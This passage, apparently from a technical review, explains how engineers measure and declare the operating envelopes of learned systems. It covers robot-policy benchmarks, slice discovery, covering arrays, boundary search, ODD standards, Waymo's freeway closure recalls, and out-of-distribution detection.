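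Rewording the instruction lowered success rates by 25 points on average, the second smallest drop, and by only 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. A small drop could mean either that the model can interpret the new wording or that it doesn't use the instruction. To test this, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one suite and fell substantially only on the suite with the longest tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero because the model had learned to associate each scene with a task, so the robot usually went on fetching the original object.

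This explanation doesn't hold for LIBERO's "Goal" suite, where the tasks share a scene but require the robot to do different things. Rewording the instruction there reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 53 percent. Wording therefore seems to matter most when the scene doesn't indicate the task. An engineer who had tested rewording only on the other suites could easily have concluded that wording was irrelevant.

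A similar follow-up explained why some models performed well under new lighting. Success fell to nearly zero when the researchers blacked out every camera, but three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of attempts when they blacked out only the fixed camera. Those models could still use the wrist camera, which works at close range, where changes in lighting have less effect.

Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each. It succeeded 57.3 percent of the time with a moved camera and 39.1 percent with a new starting position. If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, about

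0.573 × 0.391 / 0.971 ≈ 23 percent

of attempts would succeed with both. The measured rate was 19 percent. For 12 of the 15 pairs, chance was an unlikely explanation for a departure from independence. Results for single conditions can therefore make an envelope look wider than it is where conditions change together.

### Eleven hardware conditions in LIBERO-RIG

The only aspects of the robot's hardware that the seven conditions covered were its fixed camera and its starting position. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same and varied the hardware instead. It tested eleven conditions at five levels of severity each. Each level had 500 episodes per suite, with 50 starting states for each of ten tasks. Nine models completed 881,500 episodes in total.

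The table gives success rates at the middle level, pooled over the eight models that ran all four suites. Their pooled rate on unchanged hardware was 0.932.

| Condition | Range tested | Changes the images directly? | Success at middle level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of fixed camera | 5 to 50 degrees around the scene | Yes | 0.448 |
| Orientation of fixed camera | 2 to 25 degrees | Yes | 0.596 |
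| Position of robot's base | 1 cm and 2 degrees to 15 cm and 25 degrees | Yes | 0.692 |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | Off by 2 to 25 degrees | No | 0.752 |
| Fixed camera's field of view | ±2 to ±18 degrees | Yes | 0.777 |
| Control rate | 5 to 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz | No | 0.786 |
| Table height | ±1 to ±10 cm | Yes | 0.846 |
| Size of gripper pads | ±5 to ±25 percent | Only close up | 0.846 |
| Mounting of wrist camera | 1 degree and 2 mm to 15 degrees and 30 mm | Yes | 0.890 |
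| Strength of movements | ±5 to ±50 percent | No | 0.908 |
| Noise in reported hand position | 2 to 50 mm | No | 0.931 |

The success rate pooled over all eleven conditions fell from 0.932 to 0.914 at the mildest level, then to 0.845, 0.767, 0.591 and 0.509. Only the mildest level reduced the rate by less than 5 percent of its original value.

A change can lower a model's score by making the task impossible. To check for this, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the commands corrected for the calibration error, and these succeeded about as often as on the normal robot. They also found that an object needed for the task was effectively out of view in about 5 percent of the episodes with altered cameras. This was not the main reason for the failures, since OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.23 in one set of camera tests where every object stayed visible.

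The models had very different weaknesses. The next table averages the results for each changed condition over the five levels. LingBot-VA ran only the suite with the longest tasks.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera position | Calibration | Control rate | Noise in reported position | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 0.969 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.846 | 0.968 | 0.846 |
| Cosmos Policy | 0.973 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.419 | 0.971 | 0.808 |
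| OFT-Plus | 0.970 | 0.787 | 0.663 | 0.653 | 0.968 | 0.796 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.966 | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.661 | 0.964 | 0.761 |
| π₀ | 0.919 | 0.575 | 0.652 | 0.775 | 0.912 | 0.752 |
| X-VLA | 0.976 | 0.295 | 0.968 | 0.557 | 0.927 | 0.710 |
| MolmoAct | 0.845 | 0.215 | 0.507 | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.595 |
| NORA | 0.838 | 0.116 | 0.460 | 0.599 | 0.838 | 0.550 |
| LingBot-VA | 0.950 | 0.408 | 0.764 | 0.318 | 0.967 | 0.697 |

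These measurements describe part of each model's envelope. With a threshold of 0.80, OpenVLA-OFT tolerates a camera twisted by 5 degrees, a calibration error of 5 degrees and a base moved by 2 cm. X-VLA tolerates a twist of only 2 degrees, but a calibration error of 25 degrees, the largest tested, and a base moved by 10 cm. Unlike most of the models, X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach instead of the next small movement. This may explain its tolerance of calibration errors, since it can keep correcting them as the hand approaches, but X-VLA also differs from the others in its training data.

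### Faults that leave the images unchanged

Four of the eleven conditions are latent faults. A calibration error, for example, leaves every pixel of an episode's first image unchanged. Later images differ from normal ones only because the arm has moved in the wrong direction.

Changing the control rate, which is how often the arm receives a new command, cut the success rate of Cosmos Policy from 0.973 to 0.419. At 5 Hz the pooled success rate was 0.153, the lowest for any condition at that level. Before the experiment, Cui and colleagues had recorded a prediction that changing the control rate would do little harm.

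They traced much of the problem to overshooting. At the usual 20 Hz, the arm has 50 milliseconds to carry out each command and completes about 17 percent of the requested movement, so the models have learned to ask for much more than they need. At 5 Hz the arm has 200 milliseconds and completes about 64 percent. In one sequence of eight commands, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. (They measured these figures on a single sequence.)

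OpenVLA-OFT also sends eight commands before it receives a new image, so at 5 Hz it acts on old information for four times as long as usual. Its success rate at 5 Hz was 10 percent of normal. Allowing four times as much time for the task raised this to only 21 percent, while providing new images at the usual intervals raised it to 80 percent. For π₀.₅, which receives new images more often, extra time raised success from 50 to 80 percent of normal.

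Noise in the reported hand position had no measurable effect on the pooled success rate at the middle level. NORA, MolmoAct and LingBot-VA were unaffected because they don't use the reported position, and most of the other models receive it but rely mainly on the images. X-VLA does use it, and its success rate fell from 0.976 to 0.777 at the highest noise level. In these tests, the arm's controller still had the true position. When the researchers also gave the controller noisy positions, with a typical error of 2 cm, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one suite was 0.47, compared with 0.96 when only the model received them. A faulty joint sensor would affect both the model and the controller, so the pooled result doesn't show that these systems can tolerate one.

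OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT, but Fei and colleagues trained it further on the variations in LIBERO-Plus. This raised its success rate from 0.701 to 0.867 with a twisted camera and from 0.590 to 0.787 with a moved one. On the latent faults, the two models' rates differed by at most 0.01. The rates were also about equal when the wrist camera moved, a change that the extra training had not included. A test limited to the fixed camera would have made OFT-Plus look robust.

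Cui and colleagues compared their conditions with those in five earlier robot benchmarks, including LIBERO-Plus. None of the five reported tests that varied the calibration, control rate, strength of movements, wrist camera or gripper. Several of these turned out to matter a great deal, and more tests from the LIBERO-Plus list would not have revealed them. The new list is also incomplete. In a pilot study, a 400-millisecond delay in carrying out commands cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97 to 1 percent, the worst effect the team measured. They left delay out of the final benchmark because software around the model can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle, but an engineer whose robot lacks that software would still need to know about it.

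These results come from a simulator and one type of arm, with one condition changed at a time. The combined effect of a twisted camera and a calibration error is unknown, and the pairs of changes tested in LIBERO-Plus suggest that it could be worse than the separate effects imply. Cui and colleagues do not claim that their milder levels match the drift of real robots. Because the 500 episodes per suite come from only ten tasks, the 95 percent interval for the pooled rate at the middle level is 0.742 to 0.789, about twelve times wider than if every episode were independent.

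### Slice discovery

Deliberate variation can measure a variable only after someone has thought of it. Slice discovery instead begins with the system's errors and looks for something they have in common. A slice, as Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* defines it, is a set of examples that share a characteristic, such as photographs of vintage cars. It counts as an error slice if the error rate within it exceeds the overall rate by more than a chosen margin. The early methods, as *HiBug2* (2025) describes them, work roughly as follows:

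1. Run the system on labelled images and collect its errors.
2. Convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using the internal features of the system or of another network.
3. Group errors whose embeddings are close together.
4. Ask a person or a language model to describe what the images in each group share.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues similarly clustered X-rays and found that one cluster contained mostly patients without chest drains. In a larger test, the program in *Domino* (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) correctly identified 36 percent of 1,235 known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also generated the exact name of the slice in 35 percent of settings.

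More recent methods use language models and do better. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by writing the descriptions first. A language model proposes descriptions of difficulties, such as a bicycle at night, first from a short account of the task and then from captions of sample images. A second model scores every object in the test images from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each description. The program keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises.

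To compare methods, three experts defined 21 patterns of failure in object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the examples of these and of 21 similar patterns for another task. For each pattern, the researchers counted how many of a method's ten highest-ranked objects belonged. The average was 73 percent for GH-ESD, 63 percent for HiBug2 and 28 percent for an adapted version of FACTS, an older clustering method.

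Most of GH-ESD's success came from general knowledge. It scored 62 percent using only the difficulties that the language model proposed from the task description, and 21 percent using only those from the captions. Proposing difficulties from the task description is much like an engineer listing them. The comparison also cannot measure how well a method finds unexpected patterns, because the researchers removed every error outside the experts' patterns before the test.

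People can misinterpret a slice even when its images clearly have something in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports that users who correctly described most of the images in a slice still formed wrong ideas about when the model fails, and that different users drew different conclusions from the same slice. In an example from *VISLIX* (2025), a wider view of some barrels involved in a detector's errors showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. The sidecar is a likely cause, but an engineer would have to photograph the same barrels somewhere else to confirm it.

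Slice discovery is most useful for variables that are visible in the images but nobody has recorded or suspected, such as the chest drain. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the method depends on what the test data cover. If no test image shows a reflective strip, no group of errors will contain one. A latent fault is even harder to find this way, because there would be nothing in the images to group by, at least until the arm's mistakes changed the scene.

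### Covering arrays

Once engineers have a list, they can use a covering array to test every pair of settings without testing every full combination. For three yes-or-no conditions, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Rain | Night | Wet lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of yes and no. But the array never combines rain, night and a wet lens, so it would miss a detector failure that occurs only with all three. In a software example with four conditions, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) shows that 9 of 34 possible tests cover every valid pair.

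The method assumes that failures involve few conditions, and *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) directly tests how well this works for a learned system. Wan and Wang studied four models that answer written questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as blur, and each question in five ways, such as typing errors, with four strengths for each alteration. They ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions with each model, so they could work out what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

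Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, answered 540 and 658 questions correctly both in the original form and under each alteration alone. Yet they got 29 and 26 percent of these questions wrong, respectively, under at least one combination of alterations. In one case, neither a slight blur nor a few confused letters changed the answer alone, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown". This problem was hard to see in the average because the models failed fewer than 0.6 percent of the combined tests.

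Wan and Wang then allowed only 25 combined tests per question, the minimum for a covering array here, and counted how many of the vulnerable questions each strategy would find.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering arrays for pairs (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from three other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

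The arrays were better than random choice but worse than starting with the strongest alterations. They had four conditions: the kind and strength of the photograph's alteration, and the kind and strength of the question's. Many failures required a particular setting of all four, which an array covering pairs is not guaranteed to include. Engineers could instead use one condition for the photograph and one for the question, each with 20 altered settings, but covering every pair would then take all 400 tests. The combinations an array is guaranteed to cover therefore depend on how engineers divide up the conditions. Larger arrays can cover combinations of more conditions. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) notes that, for some ordinary software, arrays covering groups of four to six conditions come close to exhaustive testing.

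The best strategy used the fact that different models tend to fail under similar combinations. It requires full results from earlier models, which take a lot of testing to collect, so it suits a team replacing one model with another. The evidence comes from fairly small models and artificial alterations, but when Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests on the two Qwen models, about 90 percent failed again.

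Covering arrays can reveal unknown interactions, but only between variables that testers have already listed. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a variant that needs no named variables. The variant divides a latent space, a compressed description of images that a network has learned, into regions and generates test images from combinations of those regions. This might produce a variation that nobody had suspected, but presumably only if the network's training images contained it.

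### Searching for the boundary

Tests deep inside or far outside the envelope reveal little about where its boundary lies. Suppose a detector works up to some unknown density of fog and fails above it. Testing the middle of the range shows which half contains the boundary, and ten such tests, each halving the remaining range, narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. Evenly spaced tests would require about a thousand trials for the same precision. Real systems are harder to search because results are noisy, several conditions vary at once, and a range may have more than one boundary. For example, a robot that works at 20 Hz may fail at both lower and higher rates.

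*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) describes SYSAI, a NASA tool that handles such cases. SYSAI first runs the system in a simulator under a few settings. It fits a statistical model to predict performance under all the other settings, then picks the next test where the result should be most informative, especially near the predicted boundary. After each test, it updates the model and picks again. Finally, it describes the boundary as a geometric shape that engineers can understand.

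The researchers tried SYSAI on a network that steers an aircraft down a runway using a camera on the wing. A run counted as safe if the aircraft never strayed too far from the centre line. When SYSAI varied the brightness and contrast of the images, the boundary between safe and unsafe runs was curved, so separate limits for brightness and contrast would not have described it well. In another experiment, a black square ten pixels wide represented dirt on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions but caused large errors when it was near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel.

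In a third experiment, the researchers varied the time of day. The network had learned from images taken at 9 am, and it usually stayed within 40 feet of the centre line from then until about 1 pm. After that, its success rate fell sharply. The researchers attribute this to the shadow of the wing, which then fell on the runway. Varying a listed condition, the time of day, led them to the shadow, which they had not listed. They did not test the explanation by removing the shadow from the afternoon images, which a simulator might allow.

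A boundary search mainly shows where each variable that engineers have already listed begins to cause failures. It can also reveal an unsuspected variable that changes along with a listed one, as the shadow does with the time of day, but only if someone examines the failures. In the brightness experiment, one run failed because the aircraft had run out of fuel and never moved, which had nothing to do with the camera.

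### Attributing a drop in performance

When a system has done worse in a new setting where several things changed at once, shift attribution divides the drop between the changes. Suppose a new hospital uses a different scanner and its doctors outline tumours differently. Suppose also that the scanner alone would lower a network's score by 4 points, the outlines alone by 6 points, and both together by 14. The scanner's effect is 4 points if it changes first but 14 − 6 = 8 points if it changes second. Its Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, 6 points. The outlines get (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points, and the two values add up to the whole drop.

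The hospital usually can't change one thing at a time, so it has to estimate the separate effects from data. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) do this by reweighting, as O'Brien and colleagues did for perception systems. Gordaliza's team first draws a diagram of what causes what. For each part of the diagram, such as how the scanner produces images, they train a classifier to tell the old setting from the new one. Its outputs show how much more or less common each example would be if only that part had changed. They use these ratios as weights to estimate the network's performance under that single change, then compute the Shapley values.

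They applied this to networks that outline damaged tissue in brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis. The data came from four centres and seven annotators. When a network trained on one annotator's outlines was tested on another's, differences in annotation accounted for an average loss of 7.4 percent in the overlap between outlines, and differences in the images for 1.6 percent. When a network was tested on scans from a new centre, the images accounted for 6.5 percent and annotation for 2.6 percent. This pattern is to be expected, but the standard deviations were mostly larger than the averages. The standard deviation for the 7.4 percent figure was 8.9, so the average is a poor guide to the loss for any particular pair of annotators.

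Other methods look for the patients most affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether performance has fallen unacceptably in any sufficiently large subgroup, then tests which recorded variables could explain the drop. It checks all the recorded variables, so it can identify one that nobody had suspected. *ShapShift* (2026) notes that some earlier methods rely on domain knowledge, causal assumptions or assumptions about the structure of the shift, while the rest break down the performance drop only coarsely.

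Gordaliza and colleagues' method requires a correct causal diagram and divides the whole drop in performance among the parts of that diagram. The effect of an unrecorded variable is therefore attributed to one of those parts. If water on the lens caused a pedestrian detector to fail at a new site, most of the loss would probably be attributed to a change in the images. The engineers would then have reason to inspect the camera, where they might find the water.

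## Declaring operating conditions and noticing when a system has left them

If engineers find that water on the lens makes a self-driving car's pedestrian detector fail, they can try to improve the detector or declare that the car must not drive itself with a wet lens. The declaration protects people only if something checks the lens during the drive.

### The operational design domain

The usual definition of the operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD is the operating conditions under which an automated driving system is "specifically designed to function". It can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

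A system's operational design domain (ODD) is defined by the conditions its designers intended it to handle. If they designed it for rain, rain is in its ODD even if the system fails in half of all showers. The ODD is therefore a declared envelope, and someone has to establish separately whether the system works throughout it.

J3016 also specifies who must act when conditions fall outside the ODD. A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, must reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, for example by parking at the roadside. Only a Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

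To enforce an ODD, engineers need conditions that a device can measure. "No heavy rain" is of little use until they replace it with a limit in millimetres per hour and fit a rain sensor. A variable missing from the ODD has neither a limit nor a sensor, and Ryan and McDermid expect such gaps because people list the conditions they themselves find difficult.

### Scenarios that nobody knows are unsafe

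ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics, covers faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers harm caused when every part of a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. This field is called "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. An example of a SOTIF problem is a camera and network that have no faults but miss a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

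The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For the Honda and the Mazda in Kidd and Spivey's tests, the sorting might look like this:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | An ordinary pedestrian by day | An unusual costume that nobody has tried and the car handles well |
| Unsafe | Reflective strips, after the tests | Reflective strips, before the tests |

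Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by changing the design or excluding the scenario from the ODD. They can't do either for an unknown scenario, so under ISO 21448 they search for such scenarios by analysing which conditions could trigger a failure, running randomised simulations, driving on public roads, and collecting reports after the system goes on sale. They also set a target in advance, such as a rate of harm no higher than that of human drivers, and work out how much testing they would need to support a claim that the system meets it. Some unknown unsafe scenarios may remain, but the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The "3/n" rule from the section on test data shows how much driving that can take.

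A statistical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives some idea of how many triggers are still undiscovered. Suppose test drivers have logged 200 hazardous events and sorted them by trigger, and 30 of the triggers have appeared exactly once. The probability that the next event will have a new trigger is then roughly

N₁ / N = 30 / 200 = 15 percent.

If nearly every trigger found so far has turned up many times, the search is close to complete for that mix of driving. This estimate doesn't carry over to a new city. It also relies on engineers sorting failures by cause correctly, and they may well blame darkness for a failure that a wet lens caused.

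### What the guidance for learned components adds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detail on what a declaration must contain when a component learns from data. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole aircraft system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. Designers have to trace parameters between the two, show that their data cover the component's ODD, and monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution.

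The joint distribution of operating conditions matters because separate ranges allow combinations that never occur. If altitude ranges from 0 to 12,000 metres and air temperature from −60 to 45 °C, the ranges allow 45 °C at 12,000 metres. Many cases in a test set spread evenly over both ranges would be impossible, and a monitor that checked only the ranges would accept a pair of sensor readings even when at least one must be wrong.

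The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation and took comments until February 2026.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two car standards to AI components in road vehicles. It treats a dataset much like a manufactured part, with its own requirements, checks and maintenance. If a detector misses people wearing reflective strips, engineers should be able to trace the error to data requirements that left out such clothing or to data that didn't meet the requirements. A PAS is a provisional ISO document with a first term of three years, so this one is due for review by the end of 2027.

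With these documents, an auditor can ask for evidence about every parameter a maker has listed. They help less with a parameter that nobody listed, although the monitoring they require after release may reveal one.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. Waymo's filing with the American road-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction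 zone, or both.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a closed area. According to NHTSA, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Passenger rides gradually returned in late July, according to Sataua.

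Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city. By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars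 and had no final fix.

Waymo also has a strong safety record. Sataua reports that the company found 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than for comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from older miles may not apply to the current versions.

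This record is consistent with the DMV's finding. None of the closure incidents caused a collision, so they wouldn't appear in a count of crashes. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but even that many miles without a death would put an upper bound only on the average risk, which a rare condition barely affects.

The gap could have been in the declared, the tested or the actual envelope. Waymo sold freeway rides, and a crew can close a freeway lane on any night. Its declared conditions therefore included recognising a closure and staying out of it, even if they didn't include driving inside the closed lanes. The events in April could be explained as a gap in the list of conditions, but by November that explanation no longer works, because Waymo had already recalled its cars over the same condition.

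The actual envelope was narrower than the declared one, and testing probably fell short as well. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo expands its service through closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. Either those tests included closures like the one near Burlingame and failed to predict what happened there, or they left out a condition that Waymo knew to be dangerous.

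"Construction zone" also covers many different conditions. The Phoenix cars passed signs on a ramp, while the Bay Area cars in May passed between cones, possibly while avoiding something else. A fix for one arrangement may not work for the next. Performance could depend on something as specific as the spacing of the cones or the presence of another hazard nearby, and a list of operating conditions that includes construction zones can easily omit such a variable.

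Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV called them recurring. Judging between these descriptions would require knowing how many closures the cars passed without entering. Eleven entries in six weeks would be a much higher rate if the cars had encountered 50 closures than if they had encountered 50,000. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

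### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can monitor listed conditions with instruments such as a clock, a thermometer and a map. For unlisted ones, they use out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. They often set the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary held-out images raise no alarm. At ten images a second, the other 5 percent would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, so a practical monitor has to combine the scores of many images. If only one image in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches 90 percent of those, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms at this threshold will be correct.

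The simplest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a number zₖ for each possible label k and converts these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these probabilities as a baseline measure of confidence in 2017. It requires no extra computation and is often low for images the network gets wrong, but it can be very high for inputs far from the training data. As the section on the training distribution explained, many networks compute functions made of straight pieces and extend the last piece indefinitely. Suppose the scores for two labels differ by 2 at some input, which gives a confidence of 88 percent. If the difference grows in proportion to the input's distance, it reaches 10 at five times the distance, and the confidence rises to 99.995 percent. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks of this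 type generally become overconfident far from the training data.

Another group of scores measures distance in the network's features. If z(x) is the list of features for image x, μₖ the average list for training images with label k, and Σ the matrix that describes how the features vary together, a common choice is

M(x) = minₖ (z(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μₖ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest label. The less a feature usually varies, the more a given difference in it adds to the score. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 5 adds 25, but for an independent feature with a standard deviation of 10, the same difference adds only 0.25. The score depends on features that the network learned for its own task, which is why a detector of this kind could barely separate dogs from cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

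Engineers can also train a second network to estimate the probability density of the inputs and raise an alarm when the density is low. This method can fail badly, even though it seems the most direct. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

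Part of the reason is that an input can have high density without being typical. With 1,000 independent standard normal variables, a random draw almost always lies about √1000 ≈ 32 units from the centre, where the density is lower than at the centre by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷. A draw close to the centre would be extraordinarily rare, yet a detector that flags low density would rate it as more normal than a typical draw. Similarly, a detector trained on photographs can assign a plain grey image a higher density than typical photographs.

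### Novelty and failure

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would not tell users what they need to know, which is whether the system will work. Suppose a network processes 1,000 images, with these invented counts:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 855, no alarm needed | 45, no alarm although one is needed |
| Novel input | 60, needless alarm | 40, useful alarm |

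A perfect novelty detector would raise 100 alarms, 60 of them needless, and would miss 45 of the 85 errors.

Earlier sections gave real examples of each problematic cell. The needless alarms include the radar images that looked like outliers but that the networks classified very well, and most of the materials containing an element missing from the training data. Strong cyclones are novel inputs that weather networks handle badly when trained without any. Rain in Palo Alto is familiar but still causes errors, and a latent fault at first produces no sign that a camera-based detector could pick up.

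Confidence scores partly avoid this problem because they respond to ambiguity as well as novelty, so a blurred pedestrian in familiar rain may get a low score. But the scores fail when the network is confident and wrong, and spurious features make that more likely. In 2022 Ming, Yin and Li trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. The more reliably the background predicted the label, the worse the out-of-distribution detectors did. An empty lake is out-of-distribution because it contains no bird, but the network may confidently label it a waterbird because it has the feature the network uses to recognise them.

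Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ODP-Bench* that networks trained on photographs of faces in which most blond people are women tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond. A shortcut like this can therefore cause an error and also hide it from a detector that relies on the same network.

### Limits on learning to detect

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings no method for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can succeed in general, however much training data it has. They call detection learnable if a method trained only on ordinary examples is guaranteed to approach the lowest error that any detector in its family could achieve as those examples accumulate. The guarantee must hold whatever the OOD data turn out to be.

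One of the impossible cases arises when ordinary and OOD data overlap. The difficulty is easy to see with invented numbers. Let p be the probability of an input in the training distribution, q its probability in the unknown new distribution, and α the share of inputs in use that come from the new one. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best detector raises an alarm whenever

α · q > (1 − α) · p.

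Suppose light mist appears in 1 percent of training images and α is 0.1. If half of the new images show mist, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.009, so the detector should flag misty images. If only 0.1 percent of the new images show mist, the left side falls to 0.0001, below the right side, so the detector should accept them. The training images are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them can't show which detector is better.

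Fang and colleagues show that out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, if the family of detectors is too limited for the range of possible inputs. They also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions, for example when the two kinds of data don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the family of detectors is rich enough.

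Digital images meet the condition of being finite in number, but there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades. A guarantee for unlimited data doesn't show that a detector trained on a million images will be any good. The impossibility results are also limited, because they concern guarantees against every possible kind of OOD data. An engineer who only needs to detect fog and can collect foggy images faces a much easier problem.

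### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods use unlabelled images from a new setting to estimate how accurate a trained network will be there, rather than how novel the images are. Yu and colleagues compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained networks.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), one of the best methods, predicts a network's accuracy on new images from its confidence in its answers. If the network gets 90 percent of its validation images right, ATC finds the confidence level that 90 percent of all the validation images exceed. If only 72 percent of the images at a new hospital exceed that level, ATC predicts 72 percent accuracy there. Neighborhood Invariance (NI) slightly alters each image and checks how often the network's answer stays the same. The Agreement method measures how often separately trained networks give the same answer.

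For each dataset, the researchers ranked the networks by predicted score and by true accuracy, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / n(n² − 1),

where n is the number of networks and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of network i. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The researchers called a method effective on a dataset if ρ exceeded 0.7.

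| New data | ATC | NI | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial damage | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.991 | 9 |
| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 5 |
| Camera traps in new places (iWildCam) | 0.669 | 0.540 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camera traps in new places (TerraInc) | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.422 | 0 |
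| Tissue from another hospital | 0.296 | −0.513 | −0.637 | 2 |
| Faces, worst group | 0.392 | 0.027 | 0.162 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.052 | −0.786 | −0.530 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial damage, which earlier studies had mainly used to evaluate them. On 21 of the 29 datasets, fewer than half the methods were effective. Nine methods worked for new backgrounds, so natural changes were not always hard. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because those backgrounds mostly changed the inputs, not the relation between inputs and labels.

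The negative correlations are the most worrying results. On the chest X-rays, the networks that NI ranked highest tended to perform worst on the group of patients that needed attention, so a hospital that used NI to choose a network would have done worse than one that chose at random.

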